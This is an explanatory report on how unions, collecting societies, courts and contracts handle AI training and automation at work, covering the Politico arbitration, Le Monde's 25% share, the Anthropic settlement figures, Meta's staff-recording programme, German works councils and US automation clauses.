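| Class action settlement | The named plaintiffs, their lawyers and the defendant, with a judge's approval | Yes, until a deadline | Owners with a valid claim | Not in the Anthropic case |

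### What newsroom contracts control

The NewsGuild, which represents journalists across the United States, has won terms on how publishers use AI in their newsrooms. Its members at Politico and a sister publication, E&E News, ratified their first contract in 2024. Politico must give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

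The union brought a case over two products. "Live Summaries" put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of Politico's homepage without an editor checking it. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, according to the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*. The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' bylined articles, and editors didn't review those reports either.

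An arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025. He found that Politico had given no notice of either product and no opportunity to bargain, and that both lacked the required human oversight. After months of negotiation over a remedy, Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. These accounts come from the union's side, but the remedy is stronger than the money damages the screen unions can usually expect.

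The ruling also came slowly, fifteen months after the union filed its first grievances in August 2024. Politico could still launch a similar tool if it gave notice, bargained and had an editor check the output. The arbitrator wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human accuracy. A company with a better model might dispute that, but the duty to give notice and bargain doesn't depend on how good the model is.

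The clause probably doesn't cover training licences. Politico's owner, Axel Springer, agreed in December 2023 to let OpenAI use articles from its publications to answer questions in ChatGPT and to train models. This kind of licence doesn't bring a new tool into the newsroom, so the union would have to argue that it affects job duties in some other way.

Other newspapers are still negotiating over which jobs AI may do. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories. But its union picketed the paper in September 2026 because copy editors, photographers and others had no such guarantee, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026).

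### McClatchy's rewriting tool

The largest newsroom dispute of 2026 is at McClatchy, which owns 30 newspapers, including the Miami Herald and The Sacramento Bee. The company introduced a "Content Scaling Agent", which uses Anthropic's Claude to rewrite articles for different lengths, formats and audiences. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* reports that Kristine Sherred, a reporter in Tacoma, found that McClatchy had republished a colleague's feature in a choppier version without the colleague's byline. Sherred's union then made AI policy a central issue in its contract campaign.

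A ban on training would not have stopped McClatchy from feeding articles to a finished model, because doing so doesn't in itself train the model. A clause like Politico's might have delayed it, because McClatchy would have had to give notice and bargain first.

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised staff at 17 publications, about 40% of its NewsGuild-represented workforce, according to the NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. The company's vice president of local news told staff that it would invest in journalism that is "difficult to replicate".

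It is hard to say how much AI contributed to these layoffs, because American newspapers were cutting staff long before they had language models. The headline of Patton (2026), *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*, pairs the layoffs with AI. In Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*, an investigative reporter at The Sacramento Bee said AI was "clearly part of the plan". Whatever the cause, the union now has far fewer members at the company to press for an AI clause.

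Journalists can also withhold their bylines. In October 2026 unionised staff at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier in Ohio demanded that their employer, USA Today Co., remove their bylines from stories involving one of its AI tools, according to the NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). This could embarrass the company in front of readers, but the company would still keep the articles, because the employer normally owns them.

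### Le Monde's 25% share

French journalists have a legal claim to a share of licensing revenue. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers their own right, usually called a neighbouring right, over online uses of their publications. It also requires member states to ensure that article authors receive an "appropriate share" of the revenue. French law leaves each publisher and its staff to agree on the share.

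Le Monde agreed to pay its journalists 25% of its neighbouring-rights income. It applied the same arrangement when it licensed its journalism to OpenAI in March 2024, the first deal of this kind by a French newspaper. The licence did not require the journalists' consent, and those who objected to OpenAI could not withdraw their articles.

The 25% applies to neighbouring-rights income, which may be less than the whole fee. If a developer pays a newspaper €4 million, and the contract attributes half to neighbouring rights and half to technical services, the journalists would receive €500,000, or 12.5% of the total. A union therefore needs to see how the contract divides the money, but publishers usually treat these contracts as confidential.

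Even so, this is more than the Hollywood unions got in 2026, when the studios agreed only to discuss pay. A law entitled the French unions' members to some payment, so the unions only had to negotiate the amount.

### Publishers that ask authors, and publishers that don't

Book authors usually have no employer to bargain with, so their training terms depend largely on their publisher. In November 2024 HarperCollins asked authors for permission to include particular books in a three-year training licence with a large technology company, which news reports identified as Microsoft. The fee was $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. HarperCollins included a book only if its author agreed. Daniel Kibblesmith, who had written a children's picture book, published the offer online and turned it down.

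Academic publishers have often licensed work for AI training without asking its authors. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in May 2024 that brought an initial payment of about $10 million. Many of its authors learned of the deal from the news. Wiley, which expected $44 million from its early AI licences, confirmed that authors could not opt out. Both publishers said that authors would receive whatever their contracts provided. Book authors normally get a royalty, but journal authors usually get nothing.

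The publishers could do this because academic authors routinely sign over their copyright, or grant an exclusive licence, as a condition of publication. They may have signed decades before anyone trained a language model on books. Cambridge University Press, by contrast, wrote to its authors in 2024 to ask them to opt in.

HarperCollins let each author accept or refuse $2,500 for AI training, but gave them almost no influence over the price. A union would have tried to raise the offer, but competition law makes it risky for freelance authors to agree on a minimum. Developers also have little use for a system that makes them wait for separate answers from hundreds of thousands of people. Collective licences are meant to help with both problems.

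### The British scheme for books and journals

Three organisations run Britain's main collective licences for text. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents writers, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers, and the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences on behalf of both. They have done this for decades with photocopying in schools, universities and offices. In April 2025 they announced a licence for training generative AI, which would work roughly as follows:

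1. Writers join ALCS and publishers sign up with PLS, and both authorise their society to license their work.
2. Publishers tell PLS which of their titles may go into the AI licence, and ALCS handles the authors' side.
3. A writer or publisher who objects tells their society, which keeps the work out.
4. CLA sells AI developers permission to copy the remaining works, for training a model, for adjusting one later, or for retrieving passages when a model answers a question.
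5. CLA deducts its costs and passes the fees to the two societies, which pay their members. CLA's older licences have traditionally divided money for books about equally between authors and publishers.

The scheme is voluntary, so it doesn't license the work of people who have joined neither society. A refusal applies only to copying done after it is made.

Dividing the fees between titles is harder for training than for photocopying. CLA can survey which pages a university copies and pay the owners accordingly, but a developer copies the whole catalogue. The societies could pay the same for each title, pay by length, or try to measure how valuable each work was to the model, and each method would favour different writers.

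Payments to authors under the collective licence may be small. Suppose a developer pays £1 million for 30,000 books and the societies deduct 10%. That leaves £30 per book, or £15 for the author after an even split. An author would need well over a hundred such licences to match the $2,500 that HarperCollins offered for one. The collective licence could still be worthwhile for the many authors whose books no developer would license individually.

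Developers may also decide to train their models abroad instead of buying a licence. British law allows copying for text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain probably needs a licence. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

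### The Swedish licence for songs

STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, launched an AI licence in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make songs with AI.

Members choose whether to make their songs available through STIM. The AI company pays a fee for training on the songs and later a share of the revenue from its service. It must also use software from an outside company, Sureel, that estimates which songs influenced each output. STIM uses these estimates to divide the royalties, which it pays to the songwriters and their publishers.

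The screen unions have no comparable way to divide money for training. If the AI company owes songwriters $1 for a generated track and the software attributes 5% of the track to one song, that song's owners would receive five cents. But nobody can directly observe a song's influence on a track. A model spreads what it learns from each song across millions or billions of internal numbers, and different methods of estimating influence can give different answers, so songwriters will need some way to challenge the result.

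STIM's licence covers compositions but not recordings. A developer that trains on audio also needs permission from whoever owns the recording, usually a record label. A session guitarist who didn't write the song would get nothing from STIM, although the model may have learned from the guitar part. Musicians in that position depend on their union or their contract with the label.

In 2024 GEMA, STIM's German counterpart, proposed a different approach, asking AI music services for 30% of their net income. This avoids having to price each song in advance, but GEMA still has to decide how to share the money among its members.

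### Licences that cover people who never joined

A voluntary licence misses some writers who have never heard of the collecting society and many old books whose copyright owners can't be traced. An extended collective licence covers them by law. Once a society represents enough rights holders in a field, its licence also applies to non-members of the same kind, unless they object. The Nordic countries have used such licences since the 1960s, at first for music and other works broadcast on the radio.

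Since 2019, EU law has set conditions on collective licences that cover the work of non-members. The collecting society issuing the licence must be sufficiently representative and must treat members and non-members equally. It must publicise the licence before anyone's work is used under it, and rightsholders must be able to opt out easily at any time.

In a country with 10,000 illustrators, 6,000 might belong to a society that sells a licence for AI training. Under an ordinary collective licence, the developer may use pictures by those 6,000, minus any who refuse. Under an extended licence, it may use pictures by all 10,000. If 500 of the non-members object, the licence still covers the other 3,500 non-members, some of whom will not know that it exists. The society must set money aside for them and try to find them.

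Supporters argue that the realistic alternative for most of those 3,500 people is that developers use their pictures without paying. Opponents object that a society cannot represent people who never chose it, particularly on a technology that may reduce their income. Both arguments have some force, but the first is much stronger where training is already lawful without permission or where nobody enforces the law. Where developers need permission and generally ask for it, an extended licence takes away non-members' right to be asked.

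In late 2024, Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree that would have allowed extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI models. Many Spanish writers, illustrators and translators opposed it, partly because the licences would have covered their work unless they opted out. The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

### The Australian talks

Australia's unions tried to negotiate for creative workers at the national level. In August 2025, around the time of a government productivity summit, the national union federation, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), held talks with the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies. The Tech Council's chair, Scott Farquhar, had been calling for a copyright exception that would let developers train on published work without permission.

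ACTU secretary Sally McManus announced a breakthrough, saying the technology companies had accepted that creative workers should be paid and would help work out how. The Tech Council was more cautious, saying it was willing to look for a model but not committing its members to any payment. By the end of 2025 the two sides had not published a rate, a contract or a list of companies that would pay.

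The talks may have mattered more for their effect on legislation. In October 2025 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out the exception. The government asked its advisory group on copyright and AI to consider whether Australia should set up a paid collective licensing scheme or leave licensing to the market. Media companies, authors and musicians had also campaigned against the exception, so it is unclear how much the ACTU influenced the decision. Ruling out the exception removed an obstacle to bargaining, because developers who could legally train for free would have had little reason to negotiate with anyone.

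### The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers is the largest payment so far in a dispute over AI training data. In August 2025, two months after Judge Alsup's mixed ruling, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than face a trial over its pirated copies. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in northern California, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

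The Anthropic settlement covers 482,460 works that the company downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered the copyright in the United States by certain deadlines. These rules excluded many authors, since Anthropic had acquired millions of pirated books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). One author complained that a publisher had failed to register three of their books and would take half the money for the two it did register.

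Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the figures needed to work out the payment per book:

- The fund is $1,500,000,000.
- Lawyers' fees take $101,561,111, past expenses $2,635,197, a reserve for costs $18,220,000, and awards to the three named plaintiffs $45,000. These come to about $122.5 million.
- This leaves about $1,377.5 million for owners, who had claimed 440,490 works.
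- Dividing one by the other gives about $3,127 per work, before interest.

Authors and publishers of trade and university press books normally split this payment equally, which gives the author about $1,564. An author whose rights have reverted from the publisher keeps the whole sum. For educational books, the split depends on the contract. Bloomsbury reported that the settlement covers 14,087 of its titles, so it could receive about $21 million at roughly $1,500 each.

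The fund is fixed, so each owner's payment depends on how many others claim. The Authors Guild calculated that with only 264,809 works claimed, the payment would have been about $4,876 per work. A late surge then brought the total claimed to 91.3% of the works on the list.

The first instalment is $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. Payments were due to start in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic must pay the rest into the fund within 30 days of its stock market flotation, which took place in mid-November. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates the second instalment at around $930.

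When claimants disagree about how to split the payment for a work, that payment has to wait for a later distribution, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) reports that a textbook authors' association complained to the court in October that the process for resolving these disputes was confusing and favoured publishers. Some appeals were filed by August, including two by law firms that wanted a share of the fees.

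### Who could leave the class

Owners had until 9 February 2026 to opt out and keep their right to sue. Only 350 validly opted out by then, covering 1,802 works, about 0.4% of those on the list. The judge called the class's response "overwhelmingly favorable".

The claims rate is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. The settlement bound every owner who had not opted out, whether or not they claimed, so those who refused to claim gave up both the money and the right to sue. Owners who opted out could win up to $150,000 per work if a court found wilful infringement, but they would have to find a lawyer and might get nothing. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers opted out and have filed their own suits.

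Owners who did nothing also gave up their claims. About 42,000 works on the list had no claim by mid-April, and the owners of no more than 1,802 of them had opted out in time. The settlement therefore bound the owners of roughly 40,000 works who had neither filed a claim nor opted out. However, the administrator had sent potential owners of 99.5% of the works notices that weren't returned as undeliverable.

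The judge let the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel opt out late because she had learned of the case from a friend a day after the deadline, then had a stroke, and could not understand the English notice. Most other late requests failed. A lawyer for four objectors had asked the judge to reopen the opt-out period because key documents had only recently appeared on the settlement website. The lawyer wanted class members to have enough information "to make an informed choice", Courthouse News reported.

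### Why the payment is not consent to training

Owners gave up only claims about Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works, so the settlement did not give the company a licence. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that owners can still sue over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025, and over its models' outputs, whenever they were produced.

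The money isn't clearly payment even for past training. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of the two pirate datasets was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. It must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence, but it doesn't have to delete any models.

Several objectors also wanted a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, the deletion of models, or an end to training on scanned books. The judge ruled that the settlement could not provide any of these. Some authors interviewed in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) considered the payment small compared with the continuing threat from AI companies.

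A class action settlement that licensed future use would raise a harder problem, because it would bind everyone who failed to opt out. Google and a group of authors and publishers proposed a similar settlement for scanned books. It would have worked much like an extended collective licence, but without a law to authorise it or set safeguards. A judge rejected it in 2011, partly because copyright owners would have given up claims over future conduct. He suggested that an opt-in settlement would meet many of the objections.

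An author who accepts the Anthropic payment can still refuse to license a book to the company. But unless a higher court rejects Judge Alsup's reasoning on fair use, Anthropic can buy a printed copy of the book, scan it and train on it without permission.

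## Employers that record their staff, and agreements on automation

Office workers rarely own any copyright in their work, but records of how they answer email and fill in forms have become valuable to companies that build AI agents, which are models that operate a computer on someone's behalf. The web has many finished documents but very little on how people clicked through software to make them. Employers can collect such records from their own staff, and few employees have a contract that would stop them.

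### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), ran on a list of work apps and websites, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Meta said its models were poor at basic operations such as choosing from dropdown menus and needed examples of people doing them. Staff were told in a memo that they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*.

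Meta did not ask its staff for consent. When an employee asked how to opt out, the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The software could observe Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid personal email at work. He had also written that AI agents would "primarily do the work" in future while employees directed and reviewed them. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

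Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, later gave staff a second reason for recording them. He said that models learn from watching "really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the people it could hire through contractors, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Sued for Allegedly Using AI to Lay Off Employees on Leave*. He also assured them that no human was watching and that Meta wasn't using the data to track performance, the news site Common Dreams reported. The staff had no union to negotiate for them, though their skill was worth bargaining over if he was right about its value.

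On 12 May, Meta employees protesting against mouse-tracking technology left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers, asking colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". Paul (2026), in *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*, reports that the flyers and an online petition both cited the National Labor Relations Act. The Act protects employees who protest together about working conditions even if they have no union, but in that case it doesn't oblige the employer to negotiate with them.

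The petition, as reproduced in reasonableklout's *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, asked Meta not to collect computer-use data from employees, contingent workers or interns for AI training. The signatories objected to "nonconsensually extracting" data and warned that the software would inevitably pick up Social Security numbers and health information. They said executives could opt out but other staff could not. They also said nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, although Bosworth had told staff the project had passed one.

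California's privacy law, which the petition cited, gives employees the right to see, correct and delete their personal data and to limit some uses of sensitive data. These rights are useful once collection has begun, but they are much weaker than a right to refuse it.

In early June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. The company said in a memo that it remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard concerns about personal data, battery life and control over the timing. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that workers could also ask to leave the programme entirely, but the exemption seems to have been narrower than that. heise online's *After protests* describes exceptions for people who handled sensitive content, had bandwidth problems at home or worked in the field with limited access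 to power, but none for employees who simply didn't want to train a model.

Later that month a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open data the programme had collected. The data included private conversations, performance-related information and transcriptions, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta classed the incident as SEV 2, on an internal scale where SEV 0 is the most severe, and suspended the programme while it investigated. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

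The programme was still suspended in mid-September 2026, when its status was last publicly reported. Meta said then that it had not cancelled MCI and that participation would be optional if the programme resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on it, so staff who want their work removed from Meta's models can't tell whether it was used to train them.

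### What the protest won and what the leak stopped

The protest was the main reason for the June pauses and exemptions, judging by Meta's memo, which presented them as a response to employees' concerns. The concessions were small, since recording remained the default. The signatories replied that they wanted Meta to scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

Meta suspended the recording because of the leak. Weeks earlier it had decided to continue, even though the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and its statement in late June linked the suspension to the investigation. The June memo had also assured staff that, under strict controls, only a few engineers could access the raw data. The leak undermined that assurance and confirmed the petition's warning about security, but it was irrelevant to whether Meta should have asked for consent.

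The reason Meta promised voluntary participation is harder to identify, because the promise came after both the petition and the access-control problem. Without organised opposition, Meta might have fixed the access controls and restarted the old programme. The petition therefore probably helped, but nobody outside Meta can separate its effect from that of the access-control problem. Employees also can't enforce the promise as a contract.

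Low participation may explain some of the protest's limits. The petition eventually gathered more than 1,800 names, equal to roughly 2% of the company's workforce of about 78,000. To get a union election in the United States, organisers normally need support from 30% of the proposed bargaining unit.

Assurances without a contract are also hard for employees to check. In a lawsuit filed on 13 July, former and departing employees alleged that Meta had used AI tools to score and rank staff for the layoffs, drawing on activity data that included keystrokes, emails and browser history. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the layoff decisions. Judge William Orrick declined to halt the layoffs but has not ruled on the merits, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*. The allegation concerns several internal systems and doesn't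 establish that MCI recordings reached any of them. But an employee had no practical way to find out short of suing, while a recognised union could have demanded the relevant information.

### The union drive in London

Some of Meta's British staff went further than a petition and began to organise with United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union. They named their recruiting website Leanin.uk, after a book by Meta's former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. MCI covered US staff, so the British drive had causes beyond it. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), a London organiser says some colleagues had thought high pay was a fair trade for the risk of layoffs, but changed their minds because of monitoring and compulsory moves to AI teams, some of which labelled data.

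The organiser said the group needed only 500 people to win recognition. That is 10% of Meta's 5,000 British employees, the traditional membership threshold for asking the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body, to consider a union's claim. The union must still show majority support before the CAC orders recognition. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that the Act provides for a lower threshold.

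In September Meta signed its first union access agreement in Britain with a different union, Prospect, which represents more than 160,000 workers. Prospect may now speak to Meta's staff about membership (Telecompaper, *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*; Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access*). The union already had members at the company, and the agreement gives it a chance to recruit more, but it does not give Prospect the right to negotiate for any staff.

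Meta agreed to access voluntarily, but the 2025 Act also lets the CAC impose it on an unwilling employer. Covington describes model terms that include weekly visits and meetings, rather than an email to staff, for up to two years.

Even full recognition might not give a union the right to bargain over training data. When the CAC orders an employer to recognise a union, the order normally covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. A union that wanted a clause on recording would need Meta to agree to discuss it, or would have to use its bargaining power over pay to get one.

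### Other employers

Meta's programme is the clearest public case of an employer recording ordinary staff work across a company to train agents. Several other cases are partly similar. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked people who worked on its Grok model to film their own faces and conversations so that the model could learn to read expressions. Participants had to sign a consent form granting xAI lasting rights to the footage, and some people declined. They could see what they were being asked for, which Meta's staff mostly couldn't, but refusing an employer is still awkward.

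More than 600 people laid off by Oracle signed a letter in April 2026 asking for better severance. They say that Oracle used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. Bansal reports that Oracle would accept only individual letters, and that workers who sent them were unsuccessful. Oracle did not respond to her request for comment, and the public record doesn't show what data the company collected.

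A developer can also obtain examples of office work without recording its own staff. In January 2026, OpenAI was reported to be asking contractors, through the company Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material. The contractors are paid and can refuse, but the colleagues who helped make the files, and the former employers that probably own them, may never learn that they were uploaded.

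At Build Rocket Boy, a Scottish game studio, management secretly installed monitoring software on work devices and removed it after 40 people filed a grievance. Nobody has suggested that this was for AI training, but the TUC, Britain's union federation, says the company still won't say what it collected or why. Much like Meta's staff, the studio's workers are no longer being recorded but don't know what happened to the data.

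### Works councils in Germany

A German works council would have been involved before the software was switched on. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The rule would therefore have covered MCI despite Meta's assurance that the software had nothing to do with performance, because a log of keystrokes under an employee's account can reveal how that person works.

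Suppose a company with an office in Berlin wanted to introduce a similar programme there.

1. The company would have to tell the works council what the software records, where the data goes and who can see it. If the council needs to assess an AI system, the law since 2021 treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays.
2. The two sides would negotiate a works agreement, a written agreement that binds the employer and covers the staff. It might exclude email, require deletion after a month, forbid any use in dismissals, or let each employee decline.
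3. If they couldn't agree, either could go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision would replace the missing agreement.
4. If the company started recording without an agreement or a decision, the council could ask a labour court to stop it.

This is stronger than the notice and discussion that Hollywood writers got for training licences, because the employer can't go ahead after only hearing the council's views. It is weaker than a veto, because the conciliation board can approve the software over the council's objections. The council has no right to a training fee, but it can use its power to delay to bargain for other things.

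A works council's co-determination right also depends on who receives the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what people typed and so wasn't monitoring them. On that reasoning, an outside AI company could learn from employees' prompts without the works council having a co-determination right over it. Many German workplaces also have no council, because the law lets staff elect one wherever there are at least five permanent employees but doesn't require it. Fewer than half of private-sector employees are covered by one.

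Employees can still challenge how their data is used when a works agreement covers it. One German employer copied staff data to its American parent to test Workday, a personnel system. The works agreement allowed it to send details such as names and work telephone numbers, but the employer also sent salaries, home addresses and marital status. An employee sued. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that works agreements must meet the general requirements of data protection law and that courts can review them fully. The German Federal Labour Court then awarded the employee €200. That amount would hardly deter an employer that wanted valuable training data, though claims from several thousand employees could.

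### Why an employee's consent may not count in the EU

An employee's signature on a consent form may not count as valid consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Consent must be freely given, and the regulation's preamble says it should not be relied on where there is a clear imbalance between the two parties. European regulators consider employment a typical example. Someone who depends on a manager for pay and promotion may agree because refusing feels risky, even if nobody has threatened them. Employees must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

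Regulators accept that employees' consent can sometimes be valid. Their standard example is a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. If the employer gives everyone who would rather not appear an equivalent desk elsewhere, with no penalty, the consent of those who stay can be valid. Under German law, consent is also more likely to count as freely given if the employee gains something from it or shares the employer's interest.

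The same example could be used to judge Meta's promise to make MCI optional. Recording would be easier to justify if managers never learned who had declined and volunteers received something for taking part. It would be harder to justify during layoffs. A volunteer also can't consent for a colleague whose message appears on the screen. And withdrawing consent, like an artist's late opt-out, doesn't affect a model that has already trained on the recordings.

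In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined the accountancy firm PwC's Greek business €150,000, partly for telling staff that it processed their data on the basis of consent when they had no real choice. An employer that relies instead on its legitimate interests must show that the interest is real, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that employees' rights don't outweigh it. Meta could probably meet the first condition but would struggle more with the second, since it could pay volunteers to demonstrate dropdown menus on machines that held no private messages.

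Platformer attributes MCI's absence from Europe to these privacy laws and to worker protections. No European court or regulator has ruled on the programme, but the version Meta launched would probably be illegal there.

Employees still have to enforce these rights. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ suggests starting with a subject access request, which obliges the employer to disclose what personal data it holds about them and its legal basis for doing so. Staff can also ask for the data protection impact assessment, in which the employer assesses the risks of a project. RTÉ adds that collective channels matter more, and that staff representatives can ask for the same documents where there is no union.

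### Automation clauses in American contracts

American unions have to negotiate contracts to get the rights that German works councils have by law. They had been bargaining over machinery for generations before chatbots appeared. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's inventory, *Negotiating Tech*, collects several hundred technology provisions from well over a hundred US union contracts. Weaker provisions require an employer to tell the union about a new system or discuss it in a committee. Stronger ones guarantee retraining, preserve pay for people moved to lower-paid jobs, restrict layoffs or limit what managers may do with tracking data. Few provisions ban a technology outright.

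The inventory collects examples for negotiators and is not a random sample, so we can't use its count to estimate the share of American contracts with such a clause. It does show that employers in many industries have accepted limits on technology when a union could ask for them.

In two recent agreements, dockworkers tried to keep particular machines out, while hotel workers mostly accepted the machines and bargained over what would happen to the workers affected.

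The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. It broke off talks in June 2024 over an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without using its members' labor, and struck for three days that October. In February 2025, almost 99% of voting members approved a six-year contract with the employers' body, the United States Maritime Alliance. The contract runs to September 2030, raises pay by about 62%, and keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction.

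Semi-automated cranes, which stack containers largely by themselves while a worker remotely controls the last part of a lift, were harder to settle. The union had wanted to keep more of them out. The settlement lets employers introduce such equipment if they go through a joint process on staffing, and press accounts reported a guarantee of one extra dockworker for each crane added. Most automation clauses offer retraining or severance, whereas this one provides jobs when an employer proposes new equipment. That protects the number of jobs better than any notice period, but it also reduces the savings that make the cranes attractive to employers.

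Dockworkers have an older arrangement that is closer to a training fee. When shipping containers began to replace loose cargo around 1960, the union won a royalty on each ton moved in a container, and the money went into funds for its members. Employers could measure tons easily. A comparable royalty on AI would need a unit that both sides could count, perhaps hours recorded or tasks the agent completes.

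In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union and its bartenders' affiliate reached five-year agreements with MGM, Caesars and Wynn in November 2023, shortly before a strike deadline. The agreements cover about 40,000 people. If new technology, such as a robot bartender or automatic check-in, would affect jobs, the employer must give up to six months' notice and train staff for the work the technology creates. A worker who loses a job to technology or AI gets $2,000 for each year of service, a period of continued health cover and a chance to move to another position.

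Under the clause, a housekeeper with 12 years' service would receive $24,000. That would help someone looking for a job, but it is a modest sum for a casino company, which could easily decide that the machine was still worth buying. The clause makes replacing workers slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The cause of layoffs could also be disputed, since a hotel that installs check-in screens during a slump can blame the slump.

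### How few of the clauses reach training data

Neither agreement's main automation terms apply to training AI models. Those terms take effect when a machine arrives or a job is lost, and recording happens before either. A port employer that logged how crane operators finish each lift would be collecting examples of the part of the job that the crane can't yet do. The contract might ban full automation based on that log until 2030, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from collecting the log and keeping it for later.

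The Las Vegas agreements come closer, because they give workers some privacy from tracking technology and let the union bargain over systems that track employees' location or the messages between them. Those terms deal with surveillance, and a hotel might argue that collecting anonymous records for a model isn't surveillance, but the union would at least have contract terms to support its case.

A much smaller contract includes a protection that would have blocked part of what Meta did. In December 2024 about 25 writers, design analysts and other staff who worked on Google's help pages ratified an agreement with their employer, the consulting firm Accenture. It prohibits Accenture from monitoring their keystrokes and creates a committee in which managers must consider workers' views on software tools, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring*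 (2024). The workers wanted to limit surveillance, but a ban on logging keystrokes also keeps an employer from training AI on them, even if the contract doesn't mention AI. The ban wouldn't cover the help pages themselves, which Google can presumably use as it likes.

Contract terms that explicitly cover AI training are still hard to find outside film, music, games and journalism. This is partly because most of the contracts in the Berkeley inventory predate agents that learn from office work, and negotiators focused on the dangers they could see, such as GPS trackers and lost jobs. A union that wants training terms could borrow the veto in the actors' advertising contract.

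### The duty to bargain in Canada

Canada has gone further than the United States in regulating technological change through labour law, at least for some workers. The Canada Labour Code covers federally regulated industries such as banks, airlines, railways and telecommunications. Employers in these industries must give the union at least 120 days' notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a significant number of employees. The union can then ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board for permission to reopen bargaining mid-contract. If the board agrees, the employer normally has to delay the change until the two sides settle or a strike or lockout would be lawful.

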